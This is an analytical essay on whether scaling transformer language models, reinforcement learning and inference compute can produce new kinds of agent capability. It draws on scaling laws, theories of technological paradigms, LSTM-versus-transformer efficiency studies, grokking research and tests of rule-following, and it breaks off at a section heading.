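# Can Scaling One Machine Learning Paradigm Produce New Kinds of Agent Capability?

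## The argument that more scale cannot produce new kinds of capability

In machine learning, scaling means using more computation, data or parameters while keeping the basic method. Developers have improved language models this way since about 2019, and the leading companies plan to continue. Critics have long argued that larger models will get better at what models already do, but that some abilities differ in kind and will arrive only when a different technology replaces the present one. They often appeal to the history of machines. For example, decades of work on the propeller produced faster propeller aircraft, but the jet engine was a separate invention. The objection applies especially to AI agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps, because much of what critics find missing in current systems concerns acting and learning over time.

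### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Nearly all current models use the transformer, an architecture (how a model's parts are arranged and connected) that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

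Training starts with pretraining, in which engineers set the parameters at random, feed in an enormous body of text, and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a freshly pretrained model continues text well but answers questions poorly, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on human preferences. Developers can scale three linked quantities in pretraining: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the computation C, which is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. Pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ operations.

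Developers can also scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards by adding tasks, attempts per task and computation. The model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article from the news site Transformer, credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, though most of models' knowledge still comes from pretraining.

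Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to work on a problem, with its parameters fixed. The model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or by making several attempts and having a checking procedure pick the best.

Fairly ordinary software turns such a model into an agent. Van Duijn and colleagues call this software the harness. It writes the model's instructions, passes the model's output to tools such as a browser or a terminal, and calls the model again with the results. An agent fixing a bug might read the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try something else. An agentic capability is something that this whole loop can do across many steps. It can improve because either the model or the harness got better, but a better harness around an unchanged model is not scaling in the sense used here.

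### What the scaling law predicts

Much of the confidence in scaling goes back to a regularity in pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured the loss, which is the average prediction error on text held back from training. For each token one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and then the negative logarithm of that probability; the loss is the average of these numbers. A perfect predictor would score zero. When the researchers divided each computing budget well between model size and training, the loss followed a power law:

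L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the computation and C₀ is a constant. Similar laws held for parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and for data, with an exponent of 0.095. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and using ten times the computation multiplies it by about 0.89. The law for computation held across eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was bending at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

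A later version builds the flattening into the formula. Researchers at DeepMind fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 models, and van Duijn and colleagues give it as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. The terms in N and D shrink as the model and its training data grow. E stays, because text is partly unpredictable: no reader can be sure whether the next word will be "big" or "large". For the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. In terms of probability, that model gives the correct token about 14% on (geometric) average, and no amount of scale would lift the figure above about 18%.

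The floor is a limit on predicting text, and it does not prove that language models have little room left to improve. A model that reached it might far exceed human ability at most tasks. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) thought such a model could automate most cognitive labour, but he doubted whether anyone could build one, given how much data it would take.

The more serious difficulty is that the loss is an average. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are routine, and the one that determines whether the proof succeeds counts no more in the average than a comma. Two models can therefore differ by a few hundredths in loss while only one of them finishes the proof. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection to the usual reading of scaling laws in a 2024 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that the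 laws describe next-word prediction and that new capabilities do not appear with any comparable regularity.

Attempts to extend the scaling law to particular tasks partly support this argument. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend with pretraining loss in 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that models with the same loss and the same pretraining data have the same capabilities, even if their architectures differ. So a lower loss does mean different abilities, but a developer may have to train the larger model to find out what they are.

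Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, draw a philosophical conclusion from this gap. The claim that loss falls as a power law is easy to test by training a larger model. People care more about the claim that new cognitive abilities will emerge as loss falls, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think no result could refute it as long as its defenders name neither the abilities nor the scale at which to expect them. This is a fair objection to enthusiasts, but it doesn't support the critics either, since a formula with no term for particular abilities cannot rule any of them out. To show that scaling will not produce some ability, critics need an argument from outside the scaling laws, and many of them take it from the history of technology.

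### Four premises and a conclusion

Laid out in full, the historical argument runs as follows.

1. Today's AI agents belong to one paradigm, meaning a shared technical model and its way of solving problems, within which engineers improve a technology.
2. Every paradigm follows an S-curve: it improves slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. In the end it saturates, so that further effort brings little.
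3. Within a paradigm, scale gives more of the same. New kinds of capability come only with a successor.
4. The agentic capabilities that are still missing are new in kind.

Therefore, scaling today's paradigm will not supply the missing capabilities.

Each premise has some support. Nearly all current agents run on transformers pretrained on text. The airspeed record also fits the argument: *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how it rose to about 3,500 km/h through three or four generations of engine, each improved until it reached its limits and then replaced by a better one. (Alexander tells the story to dispute what people infer from it about AI.) For the claim that scale gives only more of the same, the sceptic in Patel's imagined debate argues by analogy that no quantity of jet fuel will get an aeroplane to the moon. The aeroplane's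 wings and engines both need air, so extra fuel lengthens the flight but cannot take the aircraft beyond the atmosphere. The capabilities that critics say are missing include learning lasting lessons from a little experience and planning with a sound model of cause and effect.

The S-curve premise is prominent in the argument, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The conclusion already follows if today's agents belong to one paradigm, new kinds of capability come only with a successor, and the missing capabilities are new in kind. Taken alone, the S-curve premise shows only that improvement will stop somewhere, and it may stop well past the point that matters. Propeller aircraft reached a ceiling in speed, but they were crossing the Atlantic long before that, so a traveller who only wanted to get across had no need to wait for the jet. Anyone arguing from saturation therefore has to show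 where the ceiling lies. The S-curve premise is more useful as support for the premise about successors. If engineers repeatedly reached the limits of one technology and then found new abilities in its replacement, that is some reason to expect the same again.

The argument is valid only if "paradigm" has the same meaning throughout, and in practice its meaning shifts. If it means pretraining ever larger text models, there is testimony that the paradigm has saturated. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, discusses a statement by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that gains from larger pretraining had levelled off. The same article calls OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, a "new paradigm". On this narrow meaning, however, the argument's first premise is false, because today's agents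 also depend on reinforcement learning and inference compute and so no longer belong to the saturated paradigm.

If "paradigm" instead means all of deep learning (neural networks with many layers), it includes today's agents, the models that came before the transformer, and some of the replacements that critics now propose. If moving from one of these to another produces a new kind of capability, it does so within the same paradigm, which contradicts the third premise.

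The critics' argument is strongest if "paradigm" has a meaning between these and refers to transformer language models together with the reinforcement learning and inference compute now applied to them. The argument then depends on whether that whole combination saturates and whether it yields only more of the same. Evidence that pretraining alone has slowed does not settle either question, and concluding from it that transformer language models are exhausted switches from one meaning of "paradigm" to another.

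The word "new" raises a similar problem. If a new capability is one that smaller models lacked, then scale has produced new capabilities many times, as AI as Normal Technology grants, and the third premise is false. If it is one that scaling cannot produce, the third premise is true by definition, but the fourth premise assumes the conclusion. The critic needs a test for newness that anyone could apply before knowing whether scaling will succeed, and such a test is hard to find for agents. For example, an agent that completes a week-long project where its predecessor got lost after an hour may have gained a faculty for planning, or it may just make fewer mistakes per step.

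### Cannot, probably will not, or costs too much

People who say that scaling will not produce some capability may mean different things. The strong claim is that no amount of scaling can produce it. One clear counterexample would refute this claim, but repeated failures could not prove it, because the next model might succeed.

A weaker form of the argument holds that scaling is unlikely to produce new kinds of capability. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the probability that it does at 90%. He described the failures of large models as evidence and complained that a critic had taken him to be claiming proof. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement about likelihood when they say there is "virtually no chance" of scaling alone leading to artificial general intelligence. But general intelligence is a far more ambitious target than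 any one agentic capability, so someone could accept their judgement and still expect larger models to plan projects and recover from their own errors.

The remaining form of the argument is that scaling becomes too expensive. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that if accuracy means one divided by the loss, it grows as the twentieth root of computation, so doubling it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Reinforcement learning looks expensive too. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. He expects increases of that size to become impractical soon, so that further gains from this kind of training would come mainly from longer,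 more expensive reasoning at the time of use.

On these figures, scaling works, but it may cost more than anyone will pay. The twentieth root describes average prediction error, so it does not give the cost of any particular ability. High costs can still end a trend. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of processor makers, who stopped raising clock speeds in the 2000s once further increases cost too much and did little for overall performance.

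The main positions differ on both the argument's premises and the strength of its claim. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define the scaling hypothesis as the view that cognitive ability rises with the computation used to train general learning algorithms. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI, however large they become. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts that a new paradigm may be necessary but thinks it could well arrive within a few years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, Transformer reports.

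The same article raises a possibility that the four premises do not cover, which is that language models might never acquire some capability themselves but become good enough at research to invent a system that has it. The critics would then be right that new kinds of capability come only with a successor, but scaling would have produced that successor.

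## What counts as one paradigm, and what changes of architecture did in machine learning

The historical argument depends on today's AI agents belonging to one paradigm, and on a test for when that paradigm has ended and another has begun. Economists and management scholars have proposed several tests, which give different results for the same events.

### Tests for a new paradigm

The economist Giovanni Dosi brought the idea of a paradigm into the study of technology with a 1982 article, *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*. He adapted it from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists normally solve puzzles inside a shared framework and that a revolution happens when they replace that framework with another. Dosi defined a technological paradigm as a model and a pattern for solving selected technological problems, based on selected scientific principles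 and material technologies. A trajectory is the course of ordinary improvement within a paradigm.

Dosi and Nelson (2009) write in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* that engineers who share a paradigm tend to look for improvements in the same ways. In microelectronics they look for ways to make circuits smaller, and the trajectory is a long exponential improvement in density, speed and cost. A paradigm in this sense is about as broad as the semiconductor or the internal combustion engine. Dosi and Nelson use a separate term for larger groups of technologies, such as all those built around electricity.

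Even so, the boundary depends on what one chooses to study. Dosi and Nelson mention a trajectory from the DC-3 airliner to the Airbus A380. The DC-3 had propellers and the A380 has jet engines, so a history of engines has a break where a history of airliners can show steady progress.

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, wanted to explain why established firms stumble over changes that look minor. RCA built a prototype of a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s and had mastered all the technology in it, but Sony won the market, for years with technology licensed from RCA. Henderson and Clark separate a product's components from its architecture, meaning the way the components fit together. An innovation may overturn the core design concept behind a component, change the links between components, do both or do neither:

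| | Links between components stay the same | Links between components change |
|---|---|---|
| **Core concepts stay** | Incremental: a better blade or a stronger motor for a ceiling fan | Architectural: a portable fan made from the same kinds of parts |
| **Core concepts change** | Modular: digital dialling in place of analogue dialling in a telephone | Radical: central air conditioning in place of fans |

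They add that these are matters of degree, so an innovation can be more or less architectural.

The marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis used a narrower criterion in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They counted a technology as a new platform only if it works on a distinctly different scientific principle. Inkjet and laser printers are two platforms because an inkjet sprays drops of ink and a laser printer attracts toner with static electricity. New parts or a new layout within either would not make a third. The criterion suits printers better than software, because all the systems discussed here run on much the same kinds of chip. For them, "scientific principle" has to mean something like a principle of computation or learning.

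### Classifying the steps that led to agents

Deep learning passes all these tests, at least when compared with hand-written rules. Engineers stopped telling the program what to look for and let a many-layered network learn it from examples. Their daily work changed from writing rules to collecting data and adjusting training. The comparison with earlier machine learning is less clear, because researchers were already training neural networks with much the same mathematics in the 1980s.

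The transformer is a harder case. Before 2017, the usual network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. It predicts the next token using only that memory of the earlier text. A transformer instead keeps a record of every earlier token in its context, the stretch of text it can take in at once. An operation called attention calculates how relevant each earlier token is and combines their records, weighted by relevance. During training, the transformer doesn't have to process positions in order, so a chip can process a whole passage in parallel.

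Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks for translation. The transformer's designers removed the recurrence and built the network around attention. This is close to an architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's sense, though it also discarded a core concept, recurrence. The transformer still learned by the same method as recurrent networks, so it is not a new platform by Sood and Tellis's criterion. In Dosi's scheme it looks like a dominant design, the arrangement an industry settles on and then stops reconsidering, as carmakers did with the petrol engine.

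The later steps changed the network itself much less. Instruction tuning, which follows pretraining, trains the model further on good answers. Reasoning models come from reinforcement learning, and much can change in them while the base model (the model before that training) stays the same. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. In the grid, the move to reinforcement learning is a modular change, because developers replaced the source of the training signal and kept most of the rest.

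Reinforcement learning is arguably also a new paradigm in Dosi's sense, because it changed where engineers look for improvements. They used to concentrate on gathering and filtering text, and now they build tasks with checkable results. Tool use and teams of agents are clearer cases. The harness can connect a model to a browser, or several models to one another, without changing the components.

| Change | New pattern of problem-solving? | Place in the grid | New scientific principle? |
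|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules to deep learning | Yes | Radical | Yes |
| LSTM to transformer | No, a new dominant design | Architectural | No |
| Instruction tuning | No | Incremental | No |
| Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning | Arguably | Modular | No |
| Tool use | No | Architectural | No |
| Teams of agents | No | Architectural | No |
| **New paradigms** | **One or two** | **One if only radical changes count, five if all but incremental ones do** | **One** |

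Several of these entries are debatable, partly because the grid depends on what counts as the product. Henderson and Clark apply it to a product sold to an end user. If that product is an agent, the neural network is one component among several, and replacing an LSTM with a transformer becomes a modular change. The network still takes in text and returns probabilities, and the rest of the system doesn't depend on how it computes them.

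On the narrowest criterion, it is therefore easy to defend the premise that today's agents belong to one paradigm. But a successor that learned in the same way would not count as a new paradigm under that criterion. This is a drawback for critics, and equating the paradigm with all of deep learning has the same drawback.

### Winning the argument by definition

Because the count is so flexible, critics can protect their claim from almost any result. Suppose a critic says in 2023 that scaling is finished, and a year later reasoning models solve problems that earlier models could not. The critic can reply that these models are a new paradigm, so the prediction was right. Van Duijn and colleagues call agentic models "another paradigm shift" because more of the learning now happens while the model is in use. This is a reasonable use of the word, but if paradigms change every two or three years,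 the claim that progress must wait for the next one implies only a short wait.

Defenders can do the opposite and call every innovation scaling. Companies talk about scaling reinforcement learning, inference compute or the number of agents, although someone first had to invent a way to use more of each. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research after that. This puts OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, in the age of scaling, although the Centre for Future Generations had called it a new paradigm.

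The usual measure of algorithmic progress has a similar bias. Researchers express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computation the old method would need to match the new one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the AI research group Epoch AI, explains that people multiply this factor by the computation used and call the product "effective compute". This is convenient for forecasting, but it converts each invention into an amount of scale. If the old method could not match the new one with any amount of computation, the factor would be infinite, and that is the case the critics care about.

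It is more informative to ask what each change did. A change may enable something the old method could not do with any realistic amount of resources, reduce the resources needed for something it could already do, or remove an obstacle to training larger models. These effects can overlap, as they do with the transformer.

### What the transformer added

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers using the same training data and context length. LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as transformers did, but they fell behind on later ones. One would expect this because an LSTM's memory has a fixed size and may lose much of a long passage.

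A recurrent network's memory limits how much text it can copy. A memory of m bits has 2^m possible states, so it can distinguish at most 2^m texts, and no amount of training will let the network repeat every random text longer than m bits. A transformer, by contrast, keeps a separate record for each token until its context is full. But a larger LSTM has a larger memory, and an LSTM whose harness let it save text to a file could copy from the file. A task that is impossible for a network of a given size may therefore be possible, with more resources, for a larger network or a better-equipped agent.

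Most of the measurements concern how much computation it takes to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to 103 published transformers and 127 other language models, largely recurrent ones. They estimated that the transformer was equivalent to using about seven times as much computation, and that all algorithmic improvements over nine years were equivalent to using roughly 20,000 times as much. Because such gains multiply, researchers compare their logarithms. Log 7 is about 20% of log 20,000, which would make the transformer worth nearly two years of ordinary progress. Ho and colleagues noted that this could be an underestimate if the transformer had also made it easier to use more computation.

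Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that possibility by training transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor that no model can beat, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a better loss, 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much.

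The gap widens because the two scaling laws have different exponents. Suppose the LSTM's loss above the floor falls as a·C^−α and the transformer's as b·C^−β, with β larger than α. If the transformer matches the LSTM using only C/f operations, then

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents were equal, the advantage f would be the same at every scale. If α were four fifths of β, each hundredfold increase in computation would multiply the advantage by about 2.5.

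Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations and estimated that replacing the LSTM produced a 352-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, that is 72% of the 3,360-fold total improvement they could account for. They conclude that progress may come in rare architectural jumps separated by long periods of small refinement. They also suggest that future gains may depend on fundamentally new architectures, which is close to what critics of scaling say.

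However, Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation assumes the curve holds for another five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. When they varied the difference between the exponents by 25% up or down, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain they could explain, but this does not test whether the curves keep their shape.

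Even if the extrapolation is right, it only partly fits the historical argument. At about 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress could amount to as little as a 20-fold gain, compared with a gain of thousands of times at the 2023 budget. The invention helped as much as it did because developers then scaled it, and much of what they gained from scaling depended on the invention. The LSTM's loss was also still falling in these experiments, only more slowly, so the LSTM doesn't resemble a propeller engine at its top speed.

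### Where the other gains came from

After 2017, changes to the transformer itself improved efficiency only a little. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model and removed its improvements one at a time, including newer ways of encoding a token's position and of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Most of these improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for replacing the LSTM, gives a total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times. A transformer without four of the main later refinements had almost the same scaling exponent as one with them.

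The other large gain they identified came from a better balance between model size and training data, with no new component. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional computation into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. This correction, known as Chinchilla scaling after DeepMind's model, gave a gain of about 3.7 times at the 2023 budget if developers had been following the earlier advice. For many models, it is uncertain whether they had.

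Better training data may have mattered more than either kind of adjustment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired transformer designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from different years and trained the resulting models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, six years of better data improved scores as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computation, and six years of better model design as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two effects were nearly independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

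The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. For the 2025 dataset, a trained classifier chose text from the whole web that was likely to improve a model. Choosing better text doesn't fit either side of a debate about scale and successors, because it keeps the architecture and doesn't require more computation.

Patel and Han think work on model design mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and communication between chips can slow the run down. Removing one of these obstacles may not improve a small model at all, so experiments at 10¹⁹ operations cannot measure the benefit. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering of training text matters less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text without harm.

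The choice of test affects the result too. The Pile, a dataset that includes code, patents and scientific papers, looked worse than the 2019 web pages in this experiment. Patel and Han think this is probably because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A developer who wanted a programming agent might have ranked the two datasets the other way round.

Studies of published models use different measures of progress and different categories for its causes. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, which took about 5,000 times as much computation to train. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 points higher on a knowledge test, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). Algorithmic progress shared across the industry contributed 0.7 of those points, and the rest came from scaling, the developer's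 own methods and differences between individual models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how quickly people completed consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with the help of different models. It attributes 56% of the time saved through newer models to training computation and 44% to algorithmic progress. The 44% is everything that computation doesn't explain, including users getting better at working with the models.

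Neither study isolates architecture, and most such work assumes that an innovation improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption openly because it lacks the data to test the alternative. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the transformer, the assumption can be badly wrong. Their example is a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. These models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when compared with ordinary transformers.

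Even estimates that agree may not support one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three well-known figures that imply the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Two of them concern training, while the third concerns running a finished model. The essay attributes most of the improvement in the third to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI also reports that the estimate by Ho and colleagues rests on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and that correcting for this might make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. Methods have probably still improved quickly, but the share of that improvement due to architecture is much less certain.

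### Current rivals to the transformer

If the transformer is a dominant design, another architecture might replace it, as it replaced the LSTM. One candidate is the xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM recurrent network. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares it with transformers and finds that it reaches a lower training loss for the same computation. The xLSTM also starts its answers sooner and produces each token faster than a transformer of the same size. All these advantages grow with the length of the text.

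Recurrent networks have the advantage on long texts because their computation grows more slowly with length. A standard transformer compares each token's record with those of all earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation in attention. A recurrent network updates a fixed-size memory at each step, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. This could matter for agents, which accumulate long histories of files, commands and error messages.

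Gundlach and colleagues deliberately used a plain LSTM of the kind available before 2017 and excluded later variants such as the xLSTM. Their experiments show that the transformer beat that older network, but not that recurrent networks can't be improved enough to compete. A redesigned recurrent network could still replace the transformer in language modelling, even though no redesigned propeller replaced the jet engine on long-distance airliners.

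Developers are pursuing other designs as well. State-space models, such as Mamba from 2023, also carry a fixed-size memory forward, but their mathematics allows parallel training. Hybrids add a few attention layers so the model can still look up exact details in earlier text. Diffusion language models begin with masked or random tokens and fill in many positions at once over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right.

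These designs are usually promoted as faster or cheaper, especially on long texts. Most still learn by the same method as before, from similar data. The finding cited in *Small-Scale Experiments*, that models with equal loss and equal data have the same capabilities whatever their architecture, suggests that changing the architecture would not by itself produce a new kind of agent. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* also supports this, since it finds one relationship between performance and model size that appears to hold for both architectures. A large enough saving could still have a qualitative effect. An agent that can keep a month of work in its context may finish projects that another has to abandon, even if both predict the next token equally well.

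### Changes that left the network alone

Measures of pretraining efficiency miss some of the changes that users noticed most, such as instruction tuning, which gets a model to answer questions instead of just continuing the text. Gundlach and colleagues classify instruction tuning as making the model more useful without making pretraining more efficient. For people who want an assistant, the ability to answer questions is a new capability, though the model had most of the knowledge in its answers before the tuning.

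Reasoning models are harder to classify. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have, although reasoning models use much more computation for each answer. This multiplier measures a saving in training computation. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also creates abilities that the base model lacked, and a compute multiplier cannot settle that question.

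Tool use is the clearest case of an added capability. A model trained on text collected last year cannot know this morning's share prices, however large it is, but it can look them up with a search tool. Of the criteria above, adding the tool counts as a new paradigm only on the loosest reading of the grid, so the premise that new kinds of capability come only with a successor paradigm is too strong. A critic may fairly answer that looking up a price was never the sort of capability in question, and that a better harness will not produce planning or learning from experience. The history of architectures does not establish that claim, so it has to be argued for each capability separately.

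Teams of agents mostly save time. Several agents can work on different parts of a project at once, each with its own context, so together they can take in more material than one model could hold. A single agent that worked through the parts in order and kept good notes could do much of the same work, but it would take longer and might miss a deadline.

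## What makes a capability new in kind

Anyone who says that scaling cannot produce new kinds of capability needs a way to recognise one. People call a capability "qualitatively new" in at least four situations:

- Progress over time jumps well above its earlier trend.
- Performance jumps as size grows, when researchers compare models that differ only in size.
- A system becomes good enough for some purpose, and people begin to rely on it.
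- A system begins to solve a problem by a different internal method.

Several of these often happen together, but each can happen alone. Addition, for example, can be done in two ways. One system stores sums with their answers and looks them up, while another follows a procedure that works for any two numbers. Both answer 23 + 45 correctly if the first system has stored that sum, but the first has no reliable way to answer a sum it hasn't stored.

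### Memorising sums and learning to add

Suppose a company sells the memorising system and adds 1,000 sums to it every month. One month the company buys a rival's collection and adds 50,000. The system's score on random sums jumps far above the trend. But it still looks up its answers, the network is no larger, and customers still have to check every answer because many sums are missing.

A score can jump as networks get larger even if they use no new method. Suppose researchers train networks of three sizes to memorise sums, then test them on pages of 20 sums, counting a page only if every answer is right. If the networks get 80%, 95% and 99% of sums right, and their errors fall at random, they complete about 1%, 36% and 82% of pages. The page score jumps even though the larger networks have only memorised more sums. None of the networks would be useful to a customer who needs nearly every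 page to be right.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) cite a well-known example in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. A language model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The acceleration was milder than these scores suggest, because the second increase in size was much larger than the first. Accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling of size over the first increase and about 19 over the second. Researchers also dispute how much such jumps depend on the scoring method, and the scores don't show how the models found their answers.

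A system can become useful in new ways while its performance improves smoothly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. A memorising system that improved by a tenth of a percentage point a month would reach 98% without any visible jump, and a shop could then stop checking the system's sums. Something similar may have happened in programming. In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, Gregory Lewis (2026) reports hearing from a few programmers that they no longer write code by hand, though coding benchmark scores kept to their earlier trend during this change.

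Finally, a model can develop a new method while its scores stay flat. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts from zero after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon answered those perfectly but did badly on the rest, as a memorising system would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

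By examining the parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers, a and b, by combining their rotations. For each possible answer c, it then calculates

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

This is largest when c is the right answer. The network does the calculation for five values of k, called frequencies, and adds the results, which largely cancel out for wrong answers. Performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted the others instead.

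They then looked for the same five frequencies earlier in training. The rotation method had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen sums barely moved. The sudden rise came afterwards, as training cleared away the memorised answers. (Training included a penalty on large parameters, which favoured one compact method over thousands of stored answers.)

This small experiment matters for the historical argument because the architecture, data and training procedure stayed the same throughout, and only the amount of computation increased. If "new in kind" means a new internal method, scaling produced something new in kind here, and the premise that this always takes a successor technology is false. A critic can still say that modular addition is a toy problem and that planning a project may be different.

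### Telling a rule from a collection of answers

Researchers can seldom take a large model apart in this way, so they usually have to infer its method from its answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) connects this difficulty to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their correct answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. No finite list of correct answers can rule out every such alternative.

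In practice, testers can rule out the more likely alternative explanations for a high score by changing the questions. Barman and colleagues gave models 214 school mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of them directly, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%. The researchers then asked each model to write a general formula for a similar problem and apply it to the new numbers. The larger model scored 86.9% on this version and the smaller one 72.0%, a considerable difference that the first test had not shown.

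Barman and colleagues also gave models an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and made the numbers longer. Qwen3-32B fell from 90% correct with 5-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers. They take such declines as evidence that models have not mastered the rule, but people who know how to add also make slips on long sums. A model that gets 90% of 5-digit sums right and slips at a constant rate per digit should get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B's 39% is only somewhat lower. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero, while a constant slip rate would have left it at about 25%, so such slips alone don't explain its failure.

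Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right, but its working carried out every step of the rule correctly in only 24 of them. The models tested are fairly small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the best agents. Checking each step would also work on an agent's record of its actions, though.

### Why "big leap" has no fixed meaning

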